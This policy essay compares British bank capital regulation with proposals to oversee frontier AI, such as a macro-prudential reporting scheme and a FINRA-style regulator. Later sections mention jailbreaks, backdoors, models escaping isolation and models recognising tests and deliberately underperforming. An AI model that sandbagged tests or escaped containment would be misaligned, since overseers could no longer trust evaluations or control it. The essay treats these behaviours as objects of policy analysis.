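Better measurement of risk is a good reason to lower the committee's capital figure. In 2015 the committee added 2.5 percentage points to the figure because the official risk weights missed some risks. If new international rules, known as Basel 3.1, bring some of those risks into the weights, keeping the whole addition would count them twice.

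Lower average risk weights are a weaker reason to cut the ratio, because they already reduce the capital that a bank needs. In 2014, British banks' risk-weighted assets were 37 per cent of their total assets, so a ratio of 14 per cent meant about £5.20 of capital for every £100 of assets. If that share had since fallen to, for illustration, 30 per cent, the old benchmark would require only £4.20, without any decision by the committee. The new benchmark of 13 per cent would require £3.90.

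This fall is harmless if the loans are safer. The Bank of England found some evidence that they are, since banks have moved towards less risky kinds of lending and reduced risk within each kind. But it found that complex and opaque lending had grown, including lending that supports investment funds and other non-bank firms. Risk weights are most likely to be wrong for loans like these.

### The former officials' objection

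David Aikman and John Vickers, two former Bank of England officials who worked on reforms to bank rules after the crisis, called the cut a "capital mistake" (Gerace, 2026, *BOE made 'capital mistake' in easing bank rules, former officials say*). They saw no compelling economic reason for the cut, which could free about £30 billion of capital across British banks, according to the March 2026 podcast episode *The Bank of England's capital mistake?*

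They object to the economic case for the cut, but that objection alone does not show that ministers were responsible. If the evidence did not call for a cut, the government's wish for growth is the obvious alternative explanation. Bailey says the benchmark has changed because the financial system has changed since 2015.

Aikman and Vickers may be biased towards rules they helped to design, but other evidence supports them. Some respondents to the committee pointed out that 13 per cent is towards the lower end of several academic estimates of the best ratio. The Bank staff paper that found negligible long-run costs from higher requirements also weakens the case for reducing them.

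The committee's confidence in the resolution regime for failed banks is also disputable. Some respondents noted that foreign authorities dealing with recent bank failures had intervened extensively outside their formal resolution regimes. Others replied that Britain's arrangements now work fully and are more credible than in 2015. The committee kept its earlier judgement that resolution justifies a lower benchmark. That judgement supports the existing discount for resolution, but it is not a reason to cut the benchmark again.

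On the Bank's 2015 estimates, though, the cut matters little either way. Lowering the ratio from 14 to 13 per cent would raise the yearly chance of a crisis by about a thirtieth of a percentage point. With a crisis costing 43 per cent of a year's GDP, the expected loss is about 14p a year for every £1,000 of national income. Cheaper loans would add between 10p and 50p. On these estimates, an outsider could not prove a committee wrong for choosing either ratio, so pressure from ministers would be hardest to detect in a decision like this.

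### The 2026 reforms

In July 2026 the committee proposed changes that would lower the leverage ratio large banks must maintain by about 0.2 percentage points overall. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of their risk, and is the main protection against wrong risk weights.

The committee was partly correcting its own mistake. When it doubled the normal countercyclical buffer to 2 per cent in 2019, it cut other risk-weighted requirements to keep banks' total protection about the same. It did not make a matching cut to the leverage rules, although part of the leverage requirement rises with the buffer. For a bank that lends only in Britain, this raised the leverage requirement by about 0.35 percentage points, or £350 million of capital for every £100 billion of lending. The committee had never intended this increase. The mistake predates all three letters,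 which supports the committee's explanation, but the committee proposed the correction only when ministers were asking for lighter rules.

The committee also had evidence for making buffers easier to use. The Bank's paper cites Mathur and colleagues (2023), who found that when the committee released the countercyclical buffer during the pandemic, the banks whose requirements fell most tightened lending by less. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore intends to make the extra buffer for large domestic banks releasable in a downturn too.

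On 26 November the committee announced that it had completed its review. Three capital requirements rise with a bank's lending in Britain: the countercyclical buffer, the extra buffer for large domestic banks, and a charge for concentrating loans in one country. They serve different purposes, but a bank that lends mostly in Britain faces all three on much the same loans. According to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), recent stress tests did not show that such banks are necessarily more exposed to downturns. The Prudential Regulation Authority will consult on lowering their average requirement from 13.6 to 13 per cent. Together with the leverage changes, the reforms would cut requirements across the major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times.

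The Bank estimates that the reforms would give banks room to lend another £175 billion. At a 13 per cent capital ratio, a company loan that counts at half its value needs £6.50 of capital per £100 lent, so £1 of spare capital supports about £15 of such loans. But banks may pay the spare capital to shareholders instead, and the major banks paid out £9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The committee's July paper gives little reason to expect a surge in lending. The committee found no evidence that banks had been restricting loans to protect their capital, and concluded that lower requirements would affect the economy mainly through the price of loans. On the 2015 estimates, cutting requirements by half a percentage point would save a borrower £25 to £50 a year on a £100,000 loan. The committee may have good reasons for the reforms, but this evidence gives little support to the £175 billion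 figure, which suits a government that wants growth.

### Did the letters cause the cuts?

The committee met on 25 November 2025, the day before Reeves sent her second letter, and again on 1 December. It published the new benchmark of 13 per cent the next day, so the second letter almost certainly came too late to influence the figure. The committee had announced the review in July, eight months after the first letter (Ritchie and Surane, *BOE to review bank capital rules for first time since 2019*). That letter might have influenced the decision to hold a review, but six years had also passed since the last one.

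Healey's letter looks more suspicious, because the committee met on 19 November 2026, three weeks after he asked for proposals on domestic lending, and then supplied them. But according to the Bank of England's record of its June meeting, the committee had already planned to report on this subject in the last quarter. It had promised an update on its assessment, whereas Healey specifically asked for proposals. He may also have known about this plan, since a Treasury official attends the committee's meetings. Dates alone cannot show whether the committee followed the Chancellor or the Chancellor asked for what the committee had already planned.

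The direction of the changes is more telling than their timing.

| When | What the committee changed or proposed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Main stress test every two years instead of every year | Less work for banks and the Bank |
| Spring 2025 | Size thresholds for the extra buffer on large domestic banks up 27 per cent | Growth in the cash value of GDP since 2019 |
| July 2025 | Individual lenders may exceed the limit on large mortgages | Some lenders wanted to use the limit more fully |
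| December 2025 | Capital benchmark down from about 14 to about 13 per cent | Changes in banks and in risk measurement |
| July 2026 | Lower leverage requirements | Side effects of the 2019 buffer decision |
| November 2026 | Lower requirements for domestic lending | Overlap between requirements |

Each reason is reasonable. The higher thresholds, for example, mostly stop inflation from drawing more banks into a stricter category. But if the committee had looked equally hard for rules that were too loose, at least one of these decisions would probably have gone the other way. The best explanation is probably that ministers influenced the committee's choice of questions more than its answers. Bailey's reply supports this, because he presented the capital review as work for the secondary objective.

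While it was loosening rules for banks, the committee also backed stronger protections for money market funds, looked into reforms of the market where investors borrow against government bonds, and began testing how private lending funds would cope with a severe downturn. Banks had spent more than a decade building up capital, and many of the weaknesses exposed since 2020 lay outside them, so a committee following the evidence might well have eased the rules for banks and tightened them elsewhere.

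The committee cut the benchmark in December 2025 while judging that risks to financial stability had increased during the year, according to the Bank of England's record of the decision. By November 2026 it thought several weaknesses were more likely to cause trouble at once. Norman (2026) had noted the same contrast in July, in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*. Some respondents argued that the greater risks called for keeping the old benchmark or raising it.

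The committee responds that the benchmark applies to normal times and the countercyclical buffer deals with changes in risk. Yet it also left the buffer at its normal 2 per cent, because British households and companies had relatively little debt and banks were still lending freely. This is consistent with its published policy, but global dangers can hurt British banks even when their domestic customers are financially healthy.

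### Disagreement behind closed doors

Recorded dissent would be better evidence of pressure, but the committee's procedures produce little of it. The law requires the chair of a meeting to seek consensus where possible, and the published record describes differences of opinion without saying who held them.

At the June 2026 meeting, some members worried that lower leverage requirements would encourage more borrowing in financial markets and weaken the core markets for British government debt. Most thought the effect would be small and that other tools could deal with it. The committee agreed to examine the question further before consulting. The record contains no objection to the 13 per cent benchmark, but under a consensus rule a member with doubts may settle for a sentence in the record of the discussion instead of voting against it. Outsiders would learn more if each member had one vote,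 as Tucker prefers, and the committee published the votes.

### Is this how the system should work?

Defenders of the committee can accept that ministers influenced it and see nothing wrong with that. Parliament created the secondary objective and gave the Chancellor the right to make recommendations. The Treasury publishes the letters and copies them to the chairs of three parliamentary committees, and the Financial Policy Committee replies to each heading in writing. A committee that ignored elected ministers would impose its own view of how much growth to give up for safety, which is what Demekas fears. Influence through published letters is also much easier to challenge than the American practice of leaving a power unused.

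This is a strong reply, but Tucker wants politicians to decide how much risk of a crisis a country will accept, and neither Reeves nor Healey did so in their letters. They asked for growth and competitiveness and left the committee responsible for keeping the system safe. A Chancellor can then take credit for cheaper mortgages and, if a bank fails, point out that the committee had been told to protect stability. A Chancellor who wrote that the country would accept a crisis every 60 years instead of every 80, in return for cheaper loans, would be taking responsibility for the choice.

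The public record also comes out later than it should. Bailey told Reeves that the record of each meeting between the Governor and the Chancellor appears within six weeks. They met on 26 February 2026 to discuss the stability report that accompanied the lower benchmark, but HM Treasury did not publish the minutes until 16 July, 20 weeks later. By then the committee had announced its next set of reforms.

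The committee has since warned publicly that reducing capital requirements "much further would risk financial instability" (Financial News, *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors*, 2026). According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the Bank fears that after deeper cuts, banks that made losses would lose investors' confidence sooner, which would make loans more expensive. If Tucker is right that officials keep their promises because they want other experts' respect, this warning should make it harder for the committee to give way to the next request, since it would have to explain what had changed.

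The committee's position is less clear on the capital that banks actually hold, which is usually more than the rules require. In 2027 the committee and the Prudential Regulation Authority plan to propose ways of reducing banks' incentives to hold this surplus. If they succeed, banks could hold less capital while the benchmark stays at 13 per cent.

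## Who has proposed this model for frontier AI, and how would it work?

Several people have proposed overseeing frontier AI with methods from finance, though hardly any of them would copy the Financial Policy Committee. The most detailed proposal is based on the capital rules that such committees adjust. Others are modelled on the self-regulation of American stockbrokers, or on the international board where financial regulators coordinate their work.

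In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, begins by distinguishing microprudential oversight, which watches individual firms, from oversight of the whole system. AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, and several have published policies for handling dangerous models. Mehta classes these measures as microprudential because each concerns a single model or release. But if testers at one company find a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, it may also work on other companies' models, and no company's own review is likely to reveal that in time.

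The scheme covers only models that companies use internally. Companies often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and few laws apply at that stage. Mehta would later extend the scheme to released models.

### Reports to a government coordinator

Companies' testers, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send reports in a standard form to a government coordinator. The reports would cover dangerous abilities such as hacking, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and hidden flaws such as backdoors.

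The coordinator would rank each report by severity and pass it to a group of experts on that kind of threat. Each group would have agreed beforehand what to do first, such as cutting a system off from the network. The most serious cases would go to the National Security Council, which advises the president. Mehta wants these groups because finding a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The British committee's experience supports this, since it had identified the weakness of pension funds four years before the gilt market broke down.

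The coordinator would also compare companies. It might notice that one type of jailbreak had worked on two companies' models in the same period, or that several companies had passed the same danger threshold at about the same time. To see how trouble could spread, it would track what the companies share, including cloud providers, training data and staff who move between them. Mehta accepts that nobody can yet measure these links well, and points out that bank regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure the links between banks.

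### Scoring a model

Each model would get three scores. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved. It multiplies the computation used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act on its own, to 1, for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. Reach measures how many people and other systems the model can affect, with 1 for the most widely deployed model.

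Mehta's worked example is an invented model that about 400 researchers use inside a company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, autonomy is 0.70 and reach is 0.15, which gives a score of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85, and reach could be 0.25. The coordinator uses the higher figures, which give a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. The company could leave that tier by disclosing enough to justify the lower figures.

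Because autonomy is measured against the current leader, nobody's score changes if every company doubles the autonomy of its models. Mehta thinks it is appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but this means that scores could stay flat while the whole industry became more dangerous, much as banks' risk models showed less risk when prices were rising.

Cumulative red-team hours measure how much time people have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts in full only if the tester is fully independent of the company and has full access to the model's internals. The formula multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access:

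| Access | Weight |
|---|---|
| Full access to the model's internals | 1.0 |
| Permission to train the model further | 0.7 |
| Use through an interface with raised limits | 0.4 |
| Ordinary use, with no view inside ("black-box") | 0.2 |

Five hundred hours by fully independent testers with black-box access count as 100 (500 × 1.0 × 0.2), the same as 200 hours by half-independent testers with full access (200 × 0.5 × 1.0). If the company raised the limits for the independent testers, their 500 hours would count as 200, so it has a reason to give outsiders more access.

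Testers of the invented model worked 1,680 hours, but only 588 of them count:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside testers | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000, so the company is 412 short. Fully independent testers could make this up in 412 hours with full access, or in 2,060 hours with black-box access. But the company's own team could do it alone in about 1,400 more hours, less than a year's work for one person, so the weights favor independent testing but don't require it. Mehta would also discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but requiring a minimum share of hours from outsiders would be more direct.

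The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long tasks. The hypothetical model reliably refuses harmful requests in simple tests but does worse on long tasks, so it scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them could score highly. Mehta cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, as a reason to value independent testers with deep access.

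### Buffers that tighten in a surge

A bank that takes more risk has to hold more capital. An AI company with a risky model would instead have to spend more time and money on safety, accept more outside audits and restrict what the model may do. In the invented example, the model could send data only to approved network destinations and could no longer write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit. The company could not give it more users or tools, and independent evaluators would have to test it before the coordinator reconsidered its tier.

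Requirements would also tighten for all the leading companies when AI advanced unusually fast, just as the countercyclical buffer rises in a lending boom. The coordinator would judge the pace with a Capability Surge Index, which would combine growth in the leading companies' total compute-at-risk, evidence that models had crossed declared danger thresholds, and the rate at which scores on standard tests were rising. The coordinator could depart from the index but would have to explain why publicly. It would look back over weeks or a few quarters, because AI changes faster than lending does.

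Mehta models the index on the gap between credit and its long-run trend, which the Basel rules use as a guide for the countercyclical buffer. This precedent is discouraging because Edge and Liang found that the gap did not predict whether countries used the buffer. Officials who can depart from an index may do so. Mehta also proposes triggers that would tighten controls as soon as a model failed a declared safety threshold, without waiting for the index. The triggers may be more useful than the index because they leave less room for delay.

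Companies would have an incentive to lower their scores without lowering the danger. Banks have done this with their own risk models, and the newest Basel rules limit how much they can gain from it. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at £50 billion and the standard method gives £100 billion, the bank must count at least £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, and proposes that companies disclose both their own score and the standard one.

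Mehta would create a special tier, called systemically important AI institutions, for developers whose failure or compromise would harm the whole industry. Mehta would choose them based on the capability of their models, the computing power they control and how much other businesses depend on them. The tier resembles the international list of the largest banks, and companies could challenge their designation in court. Mehta notes that the American council's designation rules have shifted with political cycles, but does not say who would designate the developers.

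### Who would authorise the coordinator?

Nobody has tried the scheme, and most of its numbers are illustrative, including the tier boundary, the 1,000 hours, the 0.75 minimum and the access weights, which Mehta describes as placeholders. A pilot would have to set the real values. Mehta suggests starting with one company and running exercises, such as a simulated attempt by an employee to steal a model.

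Mehta proposes that, in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, do the technical work. Because neither agency has the legal power to demand such reports or enforce the rules, the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta hopes a statute would follow.

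Mehta would have that statute limit how officials use the data, let courts review the most important decisions and expire unless legislators renewed it, because a hostile government could use the reports to spy on companies or punish them. The paper is much vaguer about what legislators would be authorising. It sets no objective for the coordinator and does not propose who would appoint its head. It also does not say how much risk of a disaster is acceptable, though any minimum number of testing hours implies an answer. Tucker would have elected politicians decide the acceptable risk before anyone set that minimum.

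### Letting the industry regulate itself

A rival group of proposals copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, traces how quickly the idea spread. Mark Thomas, a law graduate, suggested it in April, and Google published its own version in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, who chairs the council that now wants to make designation harder, had helped develop a plan for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC.

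Thomas argues for a private body partly on constitutional grounds. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas thinks formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another. The president could not remove the members of a private board. The British committee is fairly independent because it is protected from ministers, and a copy in Washington may not be able to get similar protection.

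Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A government supervisor, built around CAISI, would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule on a particular danger by a deadline and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate, which the American council cannot do.

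The body's staff would test models before deployment, including models for internal use, and inspect how companies train and monitor them. Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay their salaries, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding. Thomas dismisses committees of several agencies, such as the American council, as "cumbersome". Edge and Liang's finding about larger committees supports this view.

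A body like this would do less about dangers that build up across companies, because it would mostly check one model or developer at a time. Thomas proposes a standing committee of the companies' safety officers, who could warn the board about emerging risks. But the officers would be reporting on their own employers, and nobody would be responsible for adding up the industry's total risk.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work but worry about who would pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the public lost trust in the ratings during the crisis. They would therefore use no industry money to define what counts as safe, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with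 a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations.

This conflicts with the main advantage Thomas sees in self-regulation, that the people who build the technology can write better rules faster. Nguyen and colleagues answer this well for standards that mainly express how much danger the public should accept, because engineers have no special claim to decide that. Their answer is weaker for technical rules, since they acknowledge that much of the expertise is now inside the companies.

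They also point out that outsiders can test only what the companies let them see. Companies now grant access for one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would cover funding and access, including access to unreleased models, in one multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They want the body to admit that its early findings are provisional, because there is no settled science of testing these models. Some findings would also have to stay secret because a successful test might reveal dangerous information, such as how to attack a power grid. The public would therefore see only part of the evidence that the body was doing its job.

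### An international board and a European law

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulators. The new board would bring together national authorities to prevent or contain AI crises and deal directly with the biggest technology companies.

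The FSB is a weaker model than the British committee. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but it depends on them to put its standards into law. Most of those jurisdictions already had bank regulators when it began. Seers reported for Reuters in August 2026 that many countries still have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI models, so a board for AI would have much less to coordinate.

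The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already sets rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Thomas's threshold, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

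Mehta considers this class the closest existing precedent for the tier of systemically important developers. A model normally enters the class by crossing a published threshold, which avoids a weakness of American designation, where officials must vote on each company. But "systemic" has a different meaning here. A model can be in the class because it could do widespread harm by itself, even if it has no connection to any other model. The duties apply to each model separately and do not tighten when the whole industry speeds up. Tools that a company builds purely for its own use remain mostly outside the law.

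### How financial authorities treat frontier AI

Financial officials have begun to ask for controls on AI developers themselves. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) reports that he was worried AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. Many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could damage confidence in the whole system. He thought "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority.

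PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for developers to have adequate tests and security in place before release, so that banks are no longer the main line of defence. Bailey's phrase "appropriate steps" is vaguer, but his other statements support this interpretation. In July he wrote that the Bank had called for more international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment (Bailey, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*). In September he urged governments to do more testing before models reach the public (Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). The FSB is considering what it can do "within its mandate and expertise" (Financial Stability Board (2026)).

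The British committee's November 2026 report focuses more on AI agents inside finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that many agents could respond to the same information at once and move deposits or investments faster than banks and regulators could react. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended, just as a fire sale can result from each fund sensibly reducing its debts.

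The committee thinks the most important financial services still make limited use of agents. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 per cent of firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, while only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also noted that nobody has settled who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad transaction.

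The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It also planned an exercise for December in which the authorities would practise responding to several AI incidents at once. These measures prepare the financial system for the models that developers release. The committee could recommend that a developer delay a dangerous model if it threatened financial stability, but it has no power to order a delay.

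### Oversight at the end of 2026

The US government has intervened in particular AI releases without a settled procedure. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions by late July, and argues that the episode shows the government needs a proper regulator.

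President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security in June (EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026)). In September, a coalition of organisations was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The British committee, by contrast, publishes a policy statement for each of its powers, so critics know what it has promised.

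On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House has considered giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

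The government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
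| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is complying |

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which gave him a seat on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The task force is much closer to that council than to the British committee, since its members are government officials whom the president can replace.

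External auditors could still be an improvement, because they may see evidence that companies would not show the public. But the companies will hire them, an arrangement that Nguyen and colleagues blame for the failure of credit ratings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will start up to a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. The American council had a similar problem when it designated MetLife before the Federal Reserve had written the rules the company would have to follow.

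## Which parts of the model carry over to frontier AI?

When Parliament set up the Financial Policy Committee, the committee could rely on voters' memory of a recent crash, economists' decades of data on bank losses, and a Bank of England that was more than three hundred years old. A frontier AI committee with an identical statute could still lack most of these advantages. Nobody has tried one, so any judgement of how it would perform is an inference from the record in finance and from what researchers know about AI.

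### A disaster that voters remember

According to *Stability, agility, opportunity* (Brazier, 2019), British output was still 17 per cent below its pre-crisis path more than a decade after the crisis, a loss of about £20,000 per person. After such losses, people needed little persuading that banks should be safer, so the first committees could start strengthening banks before anyone had agreed how strong they needed to be. But memories fade, and in another speech that year, *Citizens in service, not people in power*, Brazier (2019) wanted the country to memorialise the crisis as it would any other disaster.

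No AI accident has done comparable damage, but Americans are still worried. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). One could argue from this that the public has already made up its mind and that AI policy can be settled without a disaster.

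The polls settle some questions, but people's opinions about the speed of AI don't show what they would give up to change it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might accept a new cancer drug arriving a month late but not ten years late. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, which could mean a short delay or a long one. They also disagree about how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call them very serious.

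The people who worry most about AI are split too. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, and quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). President Trump resists any slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

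This dispute is harder to settle than the one over bank capital. After 2008, bankers complained about the cost of safety, but hardly anyone argued that weaker banks would be safer. With AI, some people think slowing down is the dangerous choice because an authoritarian state might get ahead, so people who fear the same catastrophe can want opposite policies. Tucker thinks public preferences are less settled on environmental policy than on financial stability, and AI currently looks more like environmental policy.

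### No losses to count

The Bank of England's economists had past crises to study, and their two models still disagreed widely. There have been no AI catastrophes to study, and the technology's short history provides very little evidence of how likely one is. If the chance had been 50 per cent a year since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance of four years without a catastrophe. Hardly anybody thinks the chance was that high, but they don't base that view on the technology's record so far.

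Smaller incidents are plentiful and might fill the gap if they were collected through a reporting system like the one Mehta proposes. The data would help with familiar kinds of failure, such as jailbreaks, but much less with rare ones, because predicting those requires estimating how often a small failure grows into a large one. Economists could check such estimates against past crises, but AI researchers have no comparable record.

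A frequency may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI risk has fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The risk from banks also depends on people's choices. The Bank's economists needed a curve showing how the chance of a crisis fell as banks held more capital, more than they needed a single frequency. Nobody can draw such a curve for hours of testing or any other AI safeguard. An AI committee therefore could not calculate a requirement as the British committee did in 2015, and it would mislead people if it appeared to.

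### Does any AI safeguard work like capital?

A bank with £14 billion of capital can absorb a £5 billion loss whether it comes from bad mortgages, a dishonest trader or a war. Officials therefore do not have to predict the next crisis to protect banks against it. The British committee had not built up the banks' capital with a pandemic in mind, but that capital was still useful in March 2020.

The buffers in Mehta's scheme would mostly require the developer of a risky AI model to do more testing. This is a weaker protection than the word "buffer" suggests, because testing mainly finds the faults that testers look for. For example, checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon does not prevent the model from being stolen, however much checking is done.

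Some of the other controls in the scheme work more like capital. If a company runs a model on computers with no outside connection, the model cannot attack a power grid, whatever has gone wrong with it. A cap on the number of users limits the damage from faults that nobody has imagined. A defender of the analogy could say that isolation and slow release do for an AI company what shareholders' money does for a bank.

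They are the best candidates, but they cost much more. A bank that holds an extra percentage point of capital keeps lending at slightly higher rates. An AI model cut off from the internet and most users cannot do the work customers would pay for, so its owner will always be tempted to connect it. Mehta recognises that an isolated model can be connected quickly, and would never let a highly capable one score as harmless.

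Isolation also has a weakness that a bank's capital does not, because a capable AI model might try to escape it. Isolation is therefore least reliable in the case people fear most, when a capable model is trying to get out.

A bank's capital is also easier to check than an AI developer's risk. If a bank has assets of £100 billion and debts of £95 billion, its capital is £5 billion, and an auditor can verify both figures. Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent calculation, and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk the way lenders reprice a bank's.

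The closest equivalent to bank capital may be preparation by organisations outside the AI companies. A hospital able to work on paper for a week can get through an AI-assisted cyberattack, a flood or the failure of a software supplier. A committee with the British one's power to make recommendations to anyone could press hospitals, banks and power companies to prepare like this. Such preparation would do little against an engineered disease or an AI system that people could no longer shut down.

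### Tests that the subject can recognise

Banks rearrange their holdings before a stress test, which makes their results look better than they should. AI developers can do something similar by training a model on tasks that resemble the test. But Mehta (2026) cites research showing that some AI models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it, and adds that it has become harder to reliably determine what the most capable models can do.

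A bank stress test is a calculation on the bank's books. The bank can sell some bonds beforehand, but the sale will appear in its accounts, and it cannot pretend during the test to own different ones. A test of an AI model, by contrast, mostly observes how the model behaves, so a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. The developer may then be as misled as the regulator, whereas a bank's managers know when they have gamed a test.

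A pass is weaker evidence of safety when dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a test 95 times in 100 and a dangerous one passes 10 times in 100. A safe model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If dangerous models recognise half of the tests and behave well on those, they pass 55 times in 100, and a safe model is only about 1.7 times as likely to pass. More tests of the same kind would add little evidence, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

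Bank stress tests have failed badly too, and regulators still find them useful. But when a bank fails after passing, officials can go back through its books, find the wrong assumption and change it. AI testers can correct their tests this way only if they discover that the model behaved differently during testing.

Testers who can examine a model's internal workings are more like bank supervisors reading the accounts, though the science of interpreting what they find is young. Another approach is to watch the model at work. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies with the same access as employees. This is one of five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such evaluators would resemble supervisors who spend years following one large bank. They would see ordinary use, which gives a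 model fewer signs that it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want to certify a developer's processes and monitor its models continuously, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date.

### People to do the checking

The British committee directs two regulators that already inspect firms and can demand information from them. An AI committee would also need bodies to direct, and the existing ones are much weaker. Mehta sees Britain's AI Security Institute, the American testing body CAISI and the EU's AI Office as partial counterparts to central banks' expertise, since all three employ people who understand machine learning. But CAISI cannot demand reports from developers, and in 2025 the US government redirected it towards standards and innovation. Nguyen and colleagues think no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

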